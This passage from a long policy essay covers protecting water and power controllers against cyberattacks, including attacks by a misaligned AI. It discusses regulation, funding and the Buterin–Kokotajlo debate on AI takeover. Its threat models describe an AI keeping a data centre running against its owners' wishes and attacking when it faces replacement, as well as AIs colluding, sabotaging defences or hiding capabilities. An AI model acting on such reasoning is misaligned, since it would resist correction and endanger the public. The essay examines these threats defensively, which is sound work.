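| 8 | 68% | 4% |
| 10 | 60% | 0% |

Tripling the pace would finish the work in a little over eight years, after which the suppliers' extra engineers would have almost nothing to do.

Real equipment ages are less evenly spread than in the example, where 40% of the equipment would be more than 15 years old. A survey from about 2019 in T&D World's *A Researcher's Perspective on the North American Protective Relay Marketplace* found that, on average, 61% of the relays that protect power lines at Canadian utilities were that old, compared with 25% at US cooperatives. A company with mostly old relays will have to replace many of them at about the same time or keep some running past their expected life.

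Published deadlines for hardening are much less than 25 years away. The Great Refactor's translation of old code into Rust and the US government's move to quantum-resistant encryption both have a target completion date of 2030. At the ordinary pace of replacement, 84% of today's controllers would still be in use at the end of 2030, and many of them could not run the new software.

A US directive from February 2026 sets a faster schedule, but it covers edge devices, which are easier to replace. These devices, such as routers and firewalls, connect a network to the outside. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that agencies had three months to list their unsupported devices. They have a year to remove those already past their support dates and 18 months to deal with the rest. The owners in the example would replace 6% of their controllers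 in that time. The directive applies to federal civilian agencies and their contractors, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate* notes an exception for updates that would hinder critical functions.

Edge devices are a sensible place to start. CISA, the FBI and the NCSC warn in a fact sheet that state hackers use unsupported ones to enter networks and stay there. Nearly 40% of the most heavily targeted flaws in 2025 affected devices past the end of their support, according to Cisco's *Turning end-of-life technology risk into national advantage*.

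AI is improving much faster than owners replace controllers. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that by about May 2027, anyone could download a model that hacks as well as the best models of October 2026. Owners would have replaced only about 2% of their controllers by then. Cotra forecasts that AI will more likely than not be able to survive without people by early 2036, when about 64% of today's controllers would still be in use. If owners replaced controllers three times as fast, they would replace the last of today's in 2035. Forecasts like Cotra's are very uncertain, but even if this one is off by a few years, the ordinary pace would be too slow.

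### Ranking the old equipment

Dangerous equipment can stay in use for years because nobody has to decide what to do about it. The Strategist's *Legacy technology is a national security threat hiding in plain sight* blames divided responsibility among operators, boards, regulators and ministers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute report it summarises recommends a formal decision to replace or protect each system before its support ends, with a named person responsible. Cisco, which sells replacement equipment, paid for the report, but the advice is also useful to owners who don't buy any.

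The water company could make these decisions in five steps:

1. Mark every unsupported device in the inventory, and write down when support for the others will end.
2. For each device, describe the worst thing an attacker could do with it and how long the repair would take.
3. Count the barriers between the device and each possible starting point, including the internet, the office network, suppliers' accounts and the AI that schedules the pumps. If one password opens two barriers, count them as one.
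4. Start with the devices that have severe consequences and few barriers, and choose a remedy, a date and a responsible person for each.
5. Test the remedy, and repeat the ranking whenever the network changes or a much stronger AI model appears.

Age matters less than consequence and reachability. A 30-year-old controller with no network connection may be safer than a five-year-old one with a cellular modem. An invented list for the company might look like this:

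| Old equipment | Worst outcome | Decision | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room server | An intruder commands every pump | Replace it first | Attacks through new flaws or stolen logins |
| Controller on a rarely used well | The pump is wrecked | Isolate it by removing the modem | Tampering by an infected laptop or a bribed technician |
| Hilltop tank controller | The town runs out of water | Put a protective gateway in front | Attacks through the gateway or a valid login |
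| Chlorine controller | A poisonous dose | Fit a smaller dosing pump | Too little chlorine, so the water is unsafe to drink |
| Spare display computer | An intruder uses it to reach other machines | Retire it | Nothing on that computer, but staff lose a backup screen |

Dragos judged that only 3% of the industrial flaws it assessed in 2025 required immediate action. Another 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for some other protection, and 27% were not worth fixing. Those judgements reflect the threat from human attackers in 2025. An AI that can easily combine several minor flaws would probably make some of the 27% worth fixing.

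Isolating equipment is cheap, but it is often less isolated than companies think. Dragos found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81% of its assessments. The company should test the isolation by trying to reach the controller from the office and from a supplier's account, instead of trusting the network diagram. Once the controller is isolated, someone also needs to visit the well for readings.

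### Putting a protective gateway in front

A protective gateway lets a company keep an old controller and still use it remotely. The gateway requires a login, checks whether the user is allowed to give each command, and passes permitted commands to the controller in the old protocol, over a short cable that nothing else uses. The controller still accepts commands from any sender, but only the gateway can send it any.

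Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0*, reviewed published designs for connecting old equipment to modern networks and found none that focused on security. They built their own and tried it on a test network with a small computer imitating an insecure temperature controller. Data made the whole trip in less than 2.6 milliseconds, a delay too short to matter to a water pump. Their measurements of delay, memory and processor use show that the method is practical, but not how well it would withstand a skilled attacker.

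Some boxes that connect old equipment to a network do not protect it. A serial-to-IP converter, for example, takes messages from the network and puts them on an old-fashioned serial cable. Forescout's *BRIDGE:BREAK* (2026) reported 22 new flaws in converters from two makers, Lantronix and Silex. It also found thousands of converters exposed online and estimated that there are 10 million worldwide. An intruder who takes control of one can alter the readings and commands that pass through it, so a company that counts a converter as a barrier has made its ranking wrong.

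Stolen logins are the other main weakness. Dragos reports that 73% of the industrial incidents it has ever handled involved compromised credentials for a VPN or a jump host, a computer that staff must log in to before they can reach the plant. The gateway should therefore block dangerous commands even from a valid user, as the formally verified gateway for the hilltop tank would. Staff can detect a captured gateway by fitting a separate device to record the messages on the inner cable, then comparing those messages with the commands the control room sent.

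A gateway is still one of the best uses of scarce security work. Engineers can verify and patch it without touching the controller, and they can replace it every five years during the controller's 25-year life.

### Can an attacker go around the hardened parts?

If half the controllers are still vulnerable, a capable attacker can target those and ignore the rest. The Strategist describes how foreign intelligence services look for weaknesses that persist for years and combine them into a route of attack. An AI could search thousands of networks at once for such combinations. On this view, partial hardening mostly changes which equipment the attacker uses.

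The systems an attacker needs depend on its aim. An AI trying to keep a data centre running against its owners' wishes would need the cloud control plane, the substation that feeds the site and perhaps the gas supply for its generators. Controlling a hundred sewage pumps would not replace any of these, although it might help the AI blackmail someone who could provide them.

How much hardening helps depends on whether the attacker needs all of several systems or only one. Suppose there are five systems, and an AI always captures an unhardened one but has a 20% chance against each hardened one. If it needs all five and owners have hardened two, its chance of success is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If it needs only one and owners have hardened all five, its chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

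| Systems hardened | AI needs any one of the five | AI needs all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 4% |
| All five | 67% | 0.03% |

An attacker who wants to cause disruption usually needs to compromise only one of many systems. In 2024, for example, attackers used malware called FrostyGoop to send Modbus commands that turned off the heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings, as Rodda and Mavroudis recount. Hardening equipment elsewhere would not have kept those buildings warm. Taking lasting control is closer to needing every system, so hardening only some of the equipment is much more useful against it.

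The calculation assumes that the AI's chances of breaching each system are independent. If the two hardened systems use the same gateway, one flaw could open both, and the chance of breaching both rises from 4% to 20%. The AI may also try again, or switch to another data centre with weaker protection. So owners should use different products on systems that an attacker would need together, and protect every site that the attacker could use for the same purpose.

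Owners also have to protect whatever can give commands to those systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Legacy IT management* warns that attackers can use old technology to reach newer systems. The Polish attacks of December 2025 show how easily owners miss such a route. Polish grid companies typically require wind and solar farms to communicate with them over serial links, which CERT Polska says makes a direct attack from a farm on the grid company's network less likely. At one wind farm, the cellular router met the requirement with a serial link to the farm's equipment. But it also had an Ethernet connection to a network managed by the firewall that the attackers had taken over, and CERT Polska found that nobody had set any rules for the router's administration page.

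Working backwards from the most important systems makes the replacement problem smaller. If the controllers an attacker would need, together with everything that can command them, make up a tenth of a company's equipment, the company could replace that tenth in two and a half years at the ordinary rate of 4% a year, or in ten months at triple that rate. Meanwhile, other old controllers would stay in service beyond their 25 years, and some would break down.

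## Paying for and requiring utility cybersecurity

Replacing even a tenth of a utility's equipment early costs money, as do gateways, spare controllers and drills. Many utilities skip measures that would cost less than the harm they prevent, because they would pay for the protection, while other people would suffer most of the harm. Governments can require protection or help pay for it. As of late 2026, US law still requires far more of large electricity companies than of water utilities.

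### Why utilities spend too little

Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the decision an externality. Suppose an attack cuts off a town's water for three days. The utility pays $50,000 for overtime and new controllers, while the town's 3,000 residents lose $100 each per day through closed businesses and bottled water, or $900,000 in all. If basic protection cuts the yearly chance of such an attack from 5% to 1%, its value is:

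- To the utility: 4% × $50,000 = $2,000 a year
- To the residents: 4% × $900,000 = $36,000 a year

A utility that counted only its own losses would spend no more than $2,000. These numbers are invented, but outages usually cost customers more than they cost the utility. If the town owns the utility, the council should count customers' losses too. But voters notice a higher water bill and rarely give a council credit for preventing an attack.

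The gap is even wider for an attack by a misaligned AI, which might use one town's utility to reach a supplier that serves fifty other utilities. The town's residents have little reason to pay to protect the other fifty, which is a good argument for national funding.

Price regulation adds to the problem. A private utility in the United States usually needs a state commission's approval to raise its prices, which can take a year. Commissions typically let it earn a profit on the equipment it buys, but let it recover only the cost of staff and subscriptions. Its shareholders therefore gain more from a new pump than from an employee who monitors its network.

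Utilities also struggle to tell secure products from insecure ones. If two controllers look alike in the catalogue, most buyers choose the cheaper one, and the manufacturer that spent more on security loses sales. Security certification is little help, since most of the insecure products that Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari studied were certified.

### What utilities spend now

Figures on spending are patchy. In a 2021 survey by the American water industry's coordinating council, more than 40% of utilities spent less than 1% of their budget on protecting operational technology (OT). The EU's cybersecurity agency reported in 2024 that organisations in critical sectors spent a median of 9% of their IT budgets on security, or about €1.4 million, but its survey covered mostly large organisations. American electricity companies seldom publish comparable numbers.

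Differences in staffing are even larger. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on its security. Rural water systems usually have no security expert (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). More than 90% of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 people each (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*).

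### One town's budget

Suppose the town of 3,000 people has 1,200 water connections that each bring in $600 a year, or $720,000 in total. After wages, electricity, chemicals, repairs and loan payments, the utility has $30,000 left, which also has to cover burst pipes. The prices below are illustrative.

| Basic protection | One-off cost | Cost each year |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor lists every device and removes exposed modems | $8,000 | – |
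| A gateway that requires a second proof of identity | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Offline backups and a spare controller | $6,000 | $500 |
| An outside company monitors the network | – | $12,000 |
| Staff training and a yearly drill | – | $3,000 |
| Total | $18,000 | $16,500 |

The first year would cost $34,500, which is more than the utility has left. After that, protection would cost about $1.15 a month per connection. Since the residents gain $36,000 a year on average, they should be willing to pay this, but the council would have to raise the money before anything went wrong.

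The table leaves out the cost of replacing old controllers. It also leaves out a security engineer, because the town could never afford one. An engineer would cost $150,000 a year including overheads, which is $125 per connection in the town and $1.25 in a city with 120,000 connections. If 25 towns of that size shared the engineer, each would pay $6,000 a year, or $5 per connection.

### Mandatory standards for the grid

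The oldest strong requirements for utility cybersecurity in the United States are the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP). NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Congress authorized such standards in 2005, after the 2003 blackout. Fines can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day, and in 2019 one company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations.

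The standards cover the bulk grid, which roughly means power stations and lines at 100 kilovolts or more, but not most of the local networks that bring electricity to homes. Companies sort their systems into high, medium and low impact, and most sites on the bulk grid are low impact. Patching deadlines and most of the other detailed duties apply only to high- and medium-impact systems. At low-impact sites, companies need only a basic plan for things like physical security, access from outside and responding to incidents. Since April 2026, the standards have also required companies to be able to detect and cut off suppliers' remote connections to these sites.

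A power plant normally counts as medium impact if its capacity is at least 1,500 MW. Twenty solar farms of 100 MW each could all be low impact, although losing all 2,000 MW at once would be worse than losing a 1,500 MW plant. If one company ran all twenty from the same control centre, the centre would count as medium impact, but the farms would still be low impact. The attackers in Poland targeted small sites like these. In 2019 someone used a known flaw to repeatedly crash the firewalls of sPower, an American renewable energy company. The company kept losing contact with about 500 MW of wind and solar farms for minutes at a time, although no customers lost power.

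In September 2025, FERC proposed approving CIP-003-11, a stricter standard for low-impact sites. Companies would have to check the identity of remote users, protect their passwords in transit and detect malicious traffic. They would have three years after approval to comply.

CIP-015-1, a standard FERC approved in June 2025, requires power companies to monitor traffic inside their protected networks, so that they might notice an intruder who has already got past the firewall. Earlier standards concentrated on keeping intruders out. The new standard covers high-impact systems, and medium-impact systems with outside connections. Monitoring would help against an AI that moves from machine to machine, but less against one that a company has put in charge of a generator, because its commands would look normal.

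FERC first ordered NERC to write a monitoring standard in January 2023. Control centres have until October 2028 to comply and other sites until October 2030. The AI models best at hacking will probably have changed many times by then.

The effect of the standards is hard to judge. No cyberattack is publicly known to have caused a blackout in the United States, while attackers disrupted dozens of water systems in July 2026. But large electricity companies have more money and staff than small water utilities, so they would probably be better protected even without the standards.

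### Letting companies earn a return on security

In 2023 FERC began offering a financial incentive for security spending that goes beyond its requirements. A company can treat certain expenses as if they were equipment, recover them over up to five years and earn a return on the part it has not yet recovered. For example, if it spends $1 million on network monitoring, recovers $200,000 a year and earns 10%, its return is:

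10% × ($1.0m + $0.8m + $0.6m + $0.4m + $0.2m) = $300,000

This incentive reduces the bias towards buying pumps and power lines. But it applies only to electricity rates that FERC regulates, so it doesn't help water utilities or most small town-owned electricity companies. Few companies appear to have used it, and it normally ends when the spending becomes mandatory, as network monitoring soon will for many companies.

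State commissions could offer something similar to the private utilities whose prices they set. In November 2026 their national association, NARUC, passed a resolution on cybersecurity in water utilities, according to NAWC, the trade association of private water companies. The resolution does not bind commissions, but commissioners who voted for it may find it harder to reject a company's request to recover security costs.

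### The water rule that EPA withdrew

In March 2023 EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. It called this an interpretation of existing rules, which let it skip the public consultation that a new regulation needs. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They objected to the lack of consultation and argued that inspectors trained to examine wells and treatment tanks were not qualified to judge computer networks. A court suspended the policy in July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

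An older law, from 2018, still requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their computers, and to write an emergency plan. The smallest systems it covers had to certify their latest assessments by the end of June 2026. EPA inspectors found in 2024 that more than 70% of the systems they had recently visited were violating the law's basic requirements, and that some still used default passwords. The law doesn't require utilities to fix the weaknesses they find, and the town of 3,000 is too small to be covered.

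Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, writes that federal efforts have stagnated, leaving states to create their own frameworks for water, power and telecommunications.

### Reporting incidents

A US law passed in 2022 will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. The requirement takes effect only when CISA issues a final rule. The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. The draft rule would cover about 316,000 organisations but leave out most water systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer.

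Reports help CISA warn other utilities that use the same equipment. But the Minnesota attacks took only two days, so a utility that waited the full 72 hours to report would have been too late to help the others. A voluntary phone call to neighbouring utilities within the first hour would be more useful against an attacker that strikes many sites at once.

### European rules for utilities and manufacturers

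The European Union places duties on manufacturers as well as on the organisations that use their products. Three laws matter most here:

| Law | What it requires | Whom or what it leaves out | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, water and cloud computing, must manage their cyber risks and give an early warning of serious incidents within 24 hours | Most organisations with fewer than 50 staff and a low turnover | Countries had to adopt it by October 2024, but 19 had not fully done so by May 2025 |
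| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws, set them up securely and provide updates, usually for at least five years | Most duties do not cover products sold before 11 December 2027 | Makers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective products, now including software, must compensate people for injuries and damage to private property | A utility's own business losses | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 |

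NIS2 lets regulators fine the most important organisations €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and holds directors responsible for overseeing security. This should push the boards of large companies to take security seriously. A wind farm with a handful of employees may fall outside the directive unless it belongs to a bigger group.

Utilities can only buy what manufacturers sell, and the Cyber Resilience Act addresses this by placing duties on manufacturers. It should stop them from shipping controllers with the same factory password. Manufacturers often sell one model worldwide, so American utilities may benefit too. But at the ordinary replacement rate of 4% a year, only 40% of a plant's controllers would fall under the Act's main duties ten years after they begin. Five years of updates is also short for a controller that will run for 25. The Act requires manufacturers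 to set a longer period if they expect the product to be used for longer, and regulators will have to enforce this requirement.

### Liability and purchasing rules

American software makers usually disclaim liability in their licences, and a utility harmed by a flaw can seldom recover its losses. The Biden administration proposed changing this in 2023, but Congress has not passed such a law. Kramer and colleagues instead favour liability protections to encourage companies to help secure critical infrastructure. Both approaches may be useful, since courts can fairly hold a manufacturer responsible for a missing login check but would have more difficulty blaming it for a flaw that no tool could find when it sold the product.

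Governments can also refuse to buy insecure products. The US government used to require its software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office dropped the general requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for. The requirement never applied to utilities, but they might have benefited when suppliers improved products sold to both utilities and the government.

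A utility can put its own conditions into a contract, such as requiring that a controller verify new firmware, require a login, have a physical "run" switch and receive updates for 15 years. A manufacturer will probably ignore a town that buys one controller every few years. Fifty towns buying together would have more influence, and one engineer could test a sample for all of them.

### Grants and federal cuts

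The largest recent US programme for local cybersecurity offered states $1 billion over four years, mostly to pass on to local governments. Its original authority expired in September 2025. That month, CISA stopped funding a centre that shared warnings with state and local governments. The agency lost about a third of its staff that year. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys told Sabin that the federal cuts and uncertainty about grants leave communities more vulnerable.

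Money for pipes and treatment works is falling as well. Bluefield Research's *U.S. Federal Water Funding "Cliff" Masks Four Distinct Timelines* estimates that federal funding for water infrastructure will drop by 63%, from $23.4 billion in fiscal 2026 to $8.6 billion in 2027. Little of this money was meant for cybersecurity, but a town that has to pay for its own water main will have less left for a gateway.

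Some grants exclude the smallest utilities by design. EPA announced $11.75 million for ten projects to protect drinking water from cyberattacks and extreme weather, all at midsize or large systems. Kramer and colleagues propose direct funding or tax credits for the most critical companies. Setting priorities this way makes sense if money is scarce, but it would leave thousands of towns vulnerable to blackmail.

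Kramer and colleagues also want critical companies to adopt a "zero trust" design, in which every user has to prove their identity and their right to do what they are asking, wherever they connect from. Funding does not always make such changes quick. The US Defense Department has plenty of money and expertise, but its first target date for zero trust in operational technology (OT) is about 2030, and that target covers only some systems.

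### Responses to the 2026 attacks

Lawmakers in Congress and several states proposed new funding within weeks of the July attacks on water systems, according to *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (Teale, 2026). The main federal proposal for new requirements is the Water Cyber Shield Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 10 August. *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) reports that the bill would let EPA require utilities to fix weaknesses the agency identifies, and would make large utilities undergo cybersecurity evaluations. EPA would also get more funding and tools for these evaluations, according to TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late*.

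The bill would give EPA the clear authority it lacked in 2023. Schiff's office said he might try to add it to a larger package before the end of the year. The bill's chances are uncertain, since lawmakers have resisted imposing requirements on small water systems for about two decades. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate's environment committee, called the attacks frightening but argued that utilities need more resources.

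On 31 August the White House launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month trial that offers Texas water utilities free security services. The 13 participating companies include Microsoft, Google and Dragos (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). Utilities can get an assessment and help with repairs, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026).

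A town without an engineer needs practical help more than another list of recommendations. But Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and 3,000 wastewater plants. Even if the companies helped 20 a week, they would reach only 5% of them in six months. By September, White House officials were already planning to extend the approach to other sectors (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House plans to take water cyber pilot into other sectors*). Before they do, they should check how many of the weaknesses found in Texas were fixed and what happens to the utilities when the free period ends.

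DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer security experts, and the National Rural Water Association opened the Water Watch Center in August. The centre pays security companies to monitor the networks of utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, at no charge to the utilities. By 20 November it was helping utilities in 26 states. The rural association had joined the lawsuit against EPA's 2023 policy, and is now voluntarily offering some of the help its members lacked then. The centre depends on donations, and DEF CON Franklin's founder told Geller that the federal government will eventually have to step in.

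In October, Accenture, Dragos and SANS put a combined $10 million into the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation. It will give up to 500 water, electricity and gas utilities free monitoring tools, help with installing them, and training. Greig reports that any utility with less than $100 million in annual revenue can apply, which by the founders' count includes 97% of American utilities. The help has no time limit.

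The budget averages $20,000 per utility, which would cover one year of basic protection in the example town. Accenture says the money will support services that more than 100 million Americans rely on. If only 500 utilities get help, each would have to serve more than 200,000 people on average, so either the foundation will favour the largest applicants or the figure includes people whose utilities will get nothing.

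The founders may also gain customers. In June, Accenture agreed to buy a majority stake in Dragos (Alspach 2026, *Accenture Aims For OT Security Push With Dragos Deal*). A utility that has built its security around a free tool will find it hard to switch if the terms change. Sharing a tool also creates a security risk. If 500 utilities install the same monitoring software, an attacker who compromises its updates could enter them all, as happened to SolarWinds' customers.

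**Anthropic's programme.** Also in October, Anthropic began offering its strongest models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect power grids, water utilities and transport. Its 11 founding partners include Dragos, Hitachi and the controller manufacturer Rockwell Automation. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic has not said who will pay for the computing, and that it is unclear how the partners will test fixes without interrupting service. A utility that cannot afford any partner's services will benefit only indirectly, for example if Rockwell repairs a flaw in a controller the utility owns.

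Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its earlier work with defenders has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's view that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Anthropic also launched a free scanner for open-source code, which sends reports to maintainers before any person has checked them, so maintainers who already have a backlog will have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms. Anthropic caps its liability for the service at $1,000.

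The programme could also help a misaligned AI. A model that searches hundreds of plants for weaknesses gathers information on which weaknesses are still unfixed, and an engineer may give it the access needed to repair them. The partners should therefore keep each customer's results separate and revoke the model's access when the job ends.

### What the utilities object to

Utilities most often complain that governments impose duties without funding them. The complaint is fair for the example town, where the first year of basic protection would cost more than the town's whole surplus. Congress could delay each duty until the grant for it arrives. But some of the most useful steps are nearly free. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, told Willson that the attackers in July exploited the absence of controls that experts had known about for decades. Changing a factory password takes minutes,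 and a regulator can require it before any grant arrives.

Capito said that utilities "don't know what to ask for", since they have never had to deal with this problem before. A town that receives a grant without requirements could therefore easily spend it on the wrong product.

Utilities also warn that rules can produce compliance without security. Staff may spend their time collecting evidence for an auditor, and a company can pass every check while an old modem connects its controller to the internet. Regulators can reduce this risk by testing the systems themselves. They could scan the internet for exposed controllers, which requires no paperwork. For larger companies, they could hire testers each year to try to change a set point, and require the company to fix the weakness if the testers succeed.

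NAWC proposes an independent organisation, led by the water industry, that would write enforceable standards, much as NERC does for the grid. People who run water systems would probably write more practical rules than EPA would, but they might also write weaker ones, so EPA should have the power to reject them. NAWC's members have an interest in the outcome, because large private companies can usually recover the cost of compliance from customers and may be able to buy small systems that cannot comply. NAWC also wants Congress to protect sensitive information about threats from public disclosure. That is reasonable for a list of unpatched controllers, but the public should be able to see how many utilities failed their tests.

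Any of these arrangements could take years. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Sabin that attackers will always be faster than defences that depend on budget cycles and legislation. A regulator with the right powers can move more quickly, as the Transportation Security Administration did with American pipelines. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, it issued binding orders to pipeline companies within three weeks. In July it added detailed technical rules, which companies criticised as unsuitable for industrial equipment. A year later it replaced those with rules that set required results and let each company choose how to achieve them. EPA has no comparable power to issue emergency cybersecurity orders to water utilities.

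## Judging whether the barrier as a whole would hold

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about whether measures like the gateways, verified code, patches and float switches would stop a takeover if owners had the money and installed them. They disagree partly about software, but more about who else would have a powerful AI and what an AI could do without breaking into anything.

### Buterin's case for the defenders

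Buterin accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligent AI could arrive within a few years. He objects that the leading AI in *AI 2027* gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if technology advances that fast, defenders will have far better tools too.

He expects attackers to find many bugs at first, while only they have a superintelligent bug-finder. Once such tools are widely available, developers will run them on every new version before releasing it, leaving attackers little to find. He expects two kinds of bug to survive, those that come from the difficulty of stating what people want and those in programs where security hardly matters. He thinks neither kind would give an attacker full control of "the thing keeping us alive".

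Chlipala's argument supports that claim, but an attacker can do serious harm with less than full control. A controller that satisfied the first breaker formula could still have killed a repair crew.

Buterin's evidence is thin, consisting mainly of the spread of sandboxing and a chart of falling bug rates that he drew from an AI-generated survey. He has a better argument from the scenario, which gives the AI 100 million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times as fast as people. If they could not write secure code, he says, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. But this argument assumes that the copies would try, and a misaligned AI might sabotage the defences it was asked to build.

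Claude Mythos Preview was an early test of his prediction. Defenders got the model first only because Anthropic chose to limit its release, as Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes. They would not get that head start with a misaligned model that was hiding its abilities.

In *Vitalik*, an essay published in May, Buterin (2026) says that AI bug-finding is a severe but temporary problem and that defenders will end up better off than before. In September, he still saw the transition as the main difficulty, according to Crowdfund Insider (2026). That is a large concession when the attacker wants lasting control, because secure software in 2040 would not help people who had lost control in 2030.

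**Deterrence.** Buterin also argues that an imperfect defence can work. He makes the point about biological weapons, but it applies to other attacks. An AI that already has a powerful position may not risk an attack that is likely to fail at least partly.

Deterrence depends on how much the AI values carrying on as it is. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI values a successful takeover at 100, carrying on at 60, and getting caught and shut down at 0. It gains from attacking only if its chance of success is above 60%. If its developer is about to replace it, carrying on might be worth only 5, and the AI would then attack at any chance above 5%. Deterrence is therefore weakest when people are about to replace an AI or shut it down, which is also when they most need it.

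### What else has to go right

Buterin lists three preconditions for a successful defence:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the hostile AI does not control all of them.
2. The AI cannot hack every country's or city's defences and disable them immediately.
3. The AI does not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare a defence.

Software hardening helps mainly with the second. For the third, Buterin wants decision-makers to have their own AI analysts, which could warn them when a more powerful AI was manipulating them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, questioned whether such defences arrive in time, asking in the comments on Kokotajlo's post why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Utilities have been similarly slow. Attackers were breaking into American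 controllers through factory passwords in 2023, and many owners still had exposed devices in 2026.

### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo expects real events to be messier than his scenario, and he agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular plan of attack. He also agrees that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare quickly enough, but he mainly doubts that such a rival would exist. He expects the leading AI companies to absorb their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business, until nearly all advanced technology comes from two groups of misaligned AIs that can make a deal with each other.

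He fears that a rival six months behind would lose even if it survived. The stronger AI might think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or find a way to undermine their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. At least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to take that company more than three months.

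Tom Davidson replied that six months seems manageable, because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin acknowledged that a small lead grows if progress keeps speeding up. For example, if an AI's abilities double every six months, a company six months ahead stays twice as capable as its rival, but if they come to double every month, the same lead makes it 64 (2⁶) times as capable.

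Defenders that far behind would have to rely mostly on protections already in place. A relief valve works equally well against a stronger AI, but a monitoring system that depends on recognising the AI's tricks may not.

In his most important reply, Kokotajlo grants that France might have a power grid that even a superintelligence could not hack. But he argues that France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones produced by the world's two largest economies, whose governments trust the AI. He describes the AI at that stage as "the superior player" and says it would also be in a stronger position.

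This means hardening could not be a complete defence. But an AI without an army would still have to build one, which takes factories, metal and electricity, and hardening would prevent it from seizing these over a network. Hardening would not help in Kokotajlo's scenario, where governments make the mistake of building the army voluntarily, so the AI doesn't need to seize these resources.

They also disagree about strategy. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt wolves, because a powerful AI could take over any system built for universal surveillance. Kokotajlo replies that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour is not feasible. That is true of people, but hardening control rooms is much more practical because a country has far fewer of them than citizens. Both agree that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous. Kokotajlo wants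 international coordination to govern the development of advanced AI.

### Whether rival AIs would help people or each other

In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, doubted that superintelligent AIs at different companies would keep each other in check. He argued that AIs with entirely different histories could all turn out misaligned, then overthrow humanity together and divide what they seized.

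Davidson asked why the AIs would not make deals with people rather than with each other. A single AI that took people's side could expose all the others. People can also offer it a reward through courts and contracts that they intend to uphold, while AIs plotting to break the law have little reason to trust each other's promises. Davidson compared such AIs to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after destroying the rule of law. The reward might not need to be large if the AI gains little from resources beyond a certain point.

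Finnveden supports offering deals but thinks they would not be reliable, for three reasons:

- The AIs would probably find some way to communicate with each other.
- People are unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover.
- When sufficiently capable AIs accuse each other, people may be unable to tell which are misaligned.

He also thinks the AIs could avoid relying on promises by arranging for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, whereas people might not. He still thought a few people could make a credible offer without everyone's agreement.

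Recent evidence supports Finnveden's first point. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) discusses a message board used by OpenAI agents and expects that agents will increasingly create their own ways to communicate as they become more capable. Buterin now takes the danger seriously too. According to Haberler's *Buterin'den yapay zeka güvenliği için kripto önerisi* (2026), he proposes adapting methods that make collusion harder in blockchain governance to stop powerful models from jointly escaping human oversight.

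The third point matters less for software flaws than for accusations in general. An AI that reports a backdoor in a gateway can supply the message that opens it, and an engineer can try the message on a spare device, so nobody has to decide which AI is honest. A company could therefore have one developer's AI write the gateway's code and reward another developer's AI for breaking it, although the two AIs might agree to keep quiet about a flaw.

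### Does the software have to be nearly perfect?

In 2022 a researcher who builds programming tools and a security specialist with some 25 years' experience had a narrower argument online. The researcher said that unhackable systems are possible because every flaw results from somebody's mistake. He pointed to seL4 and other verified software. He then asked how much safer people would be from a dangerous AI if nearly all important software, old and new, were that good.

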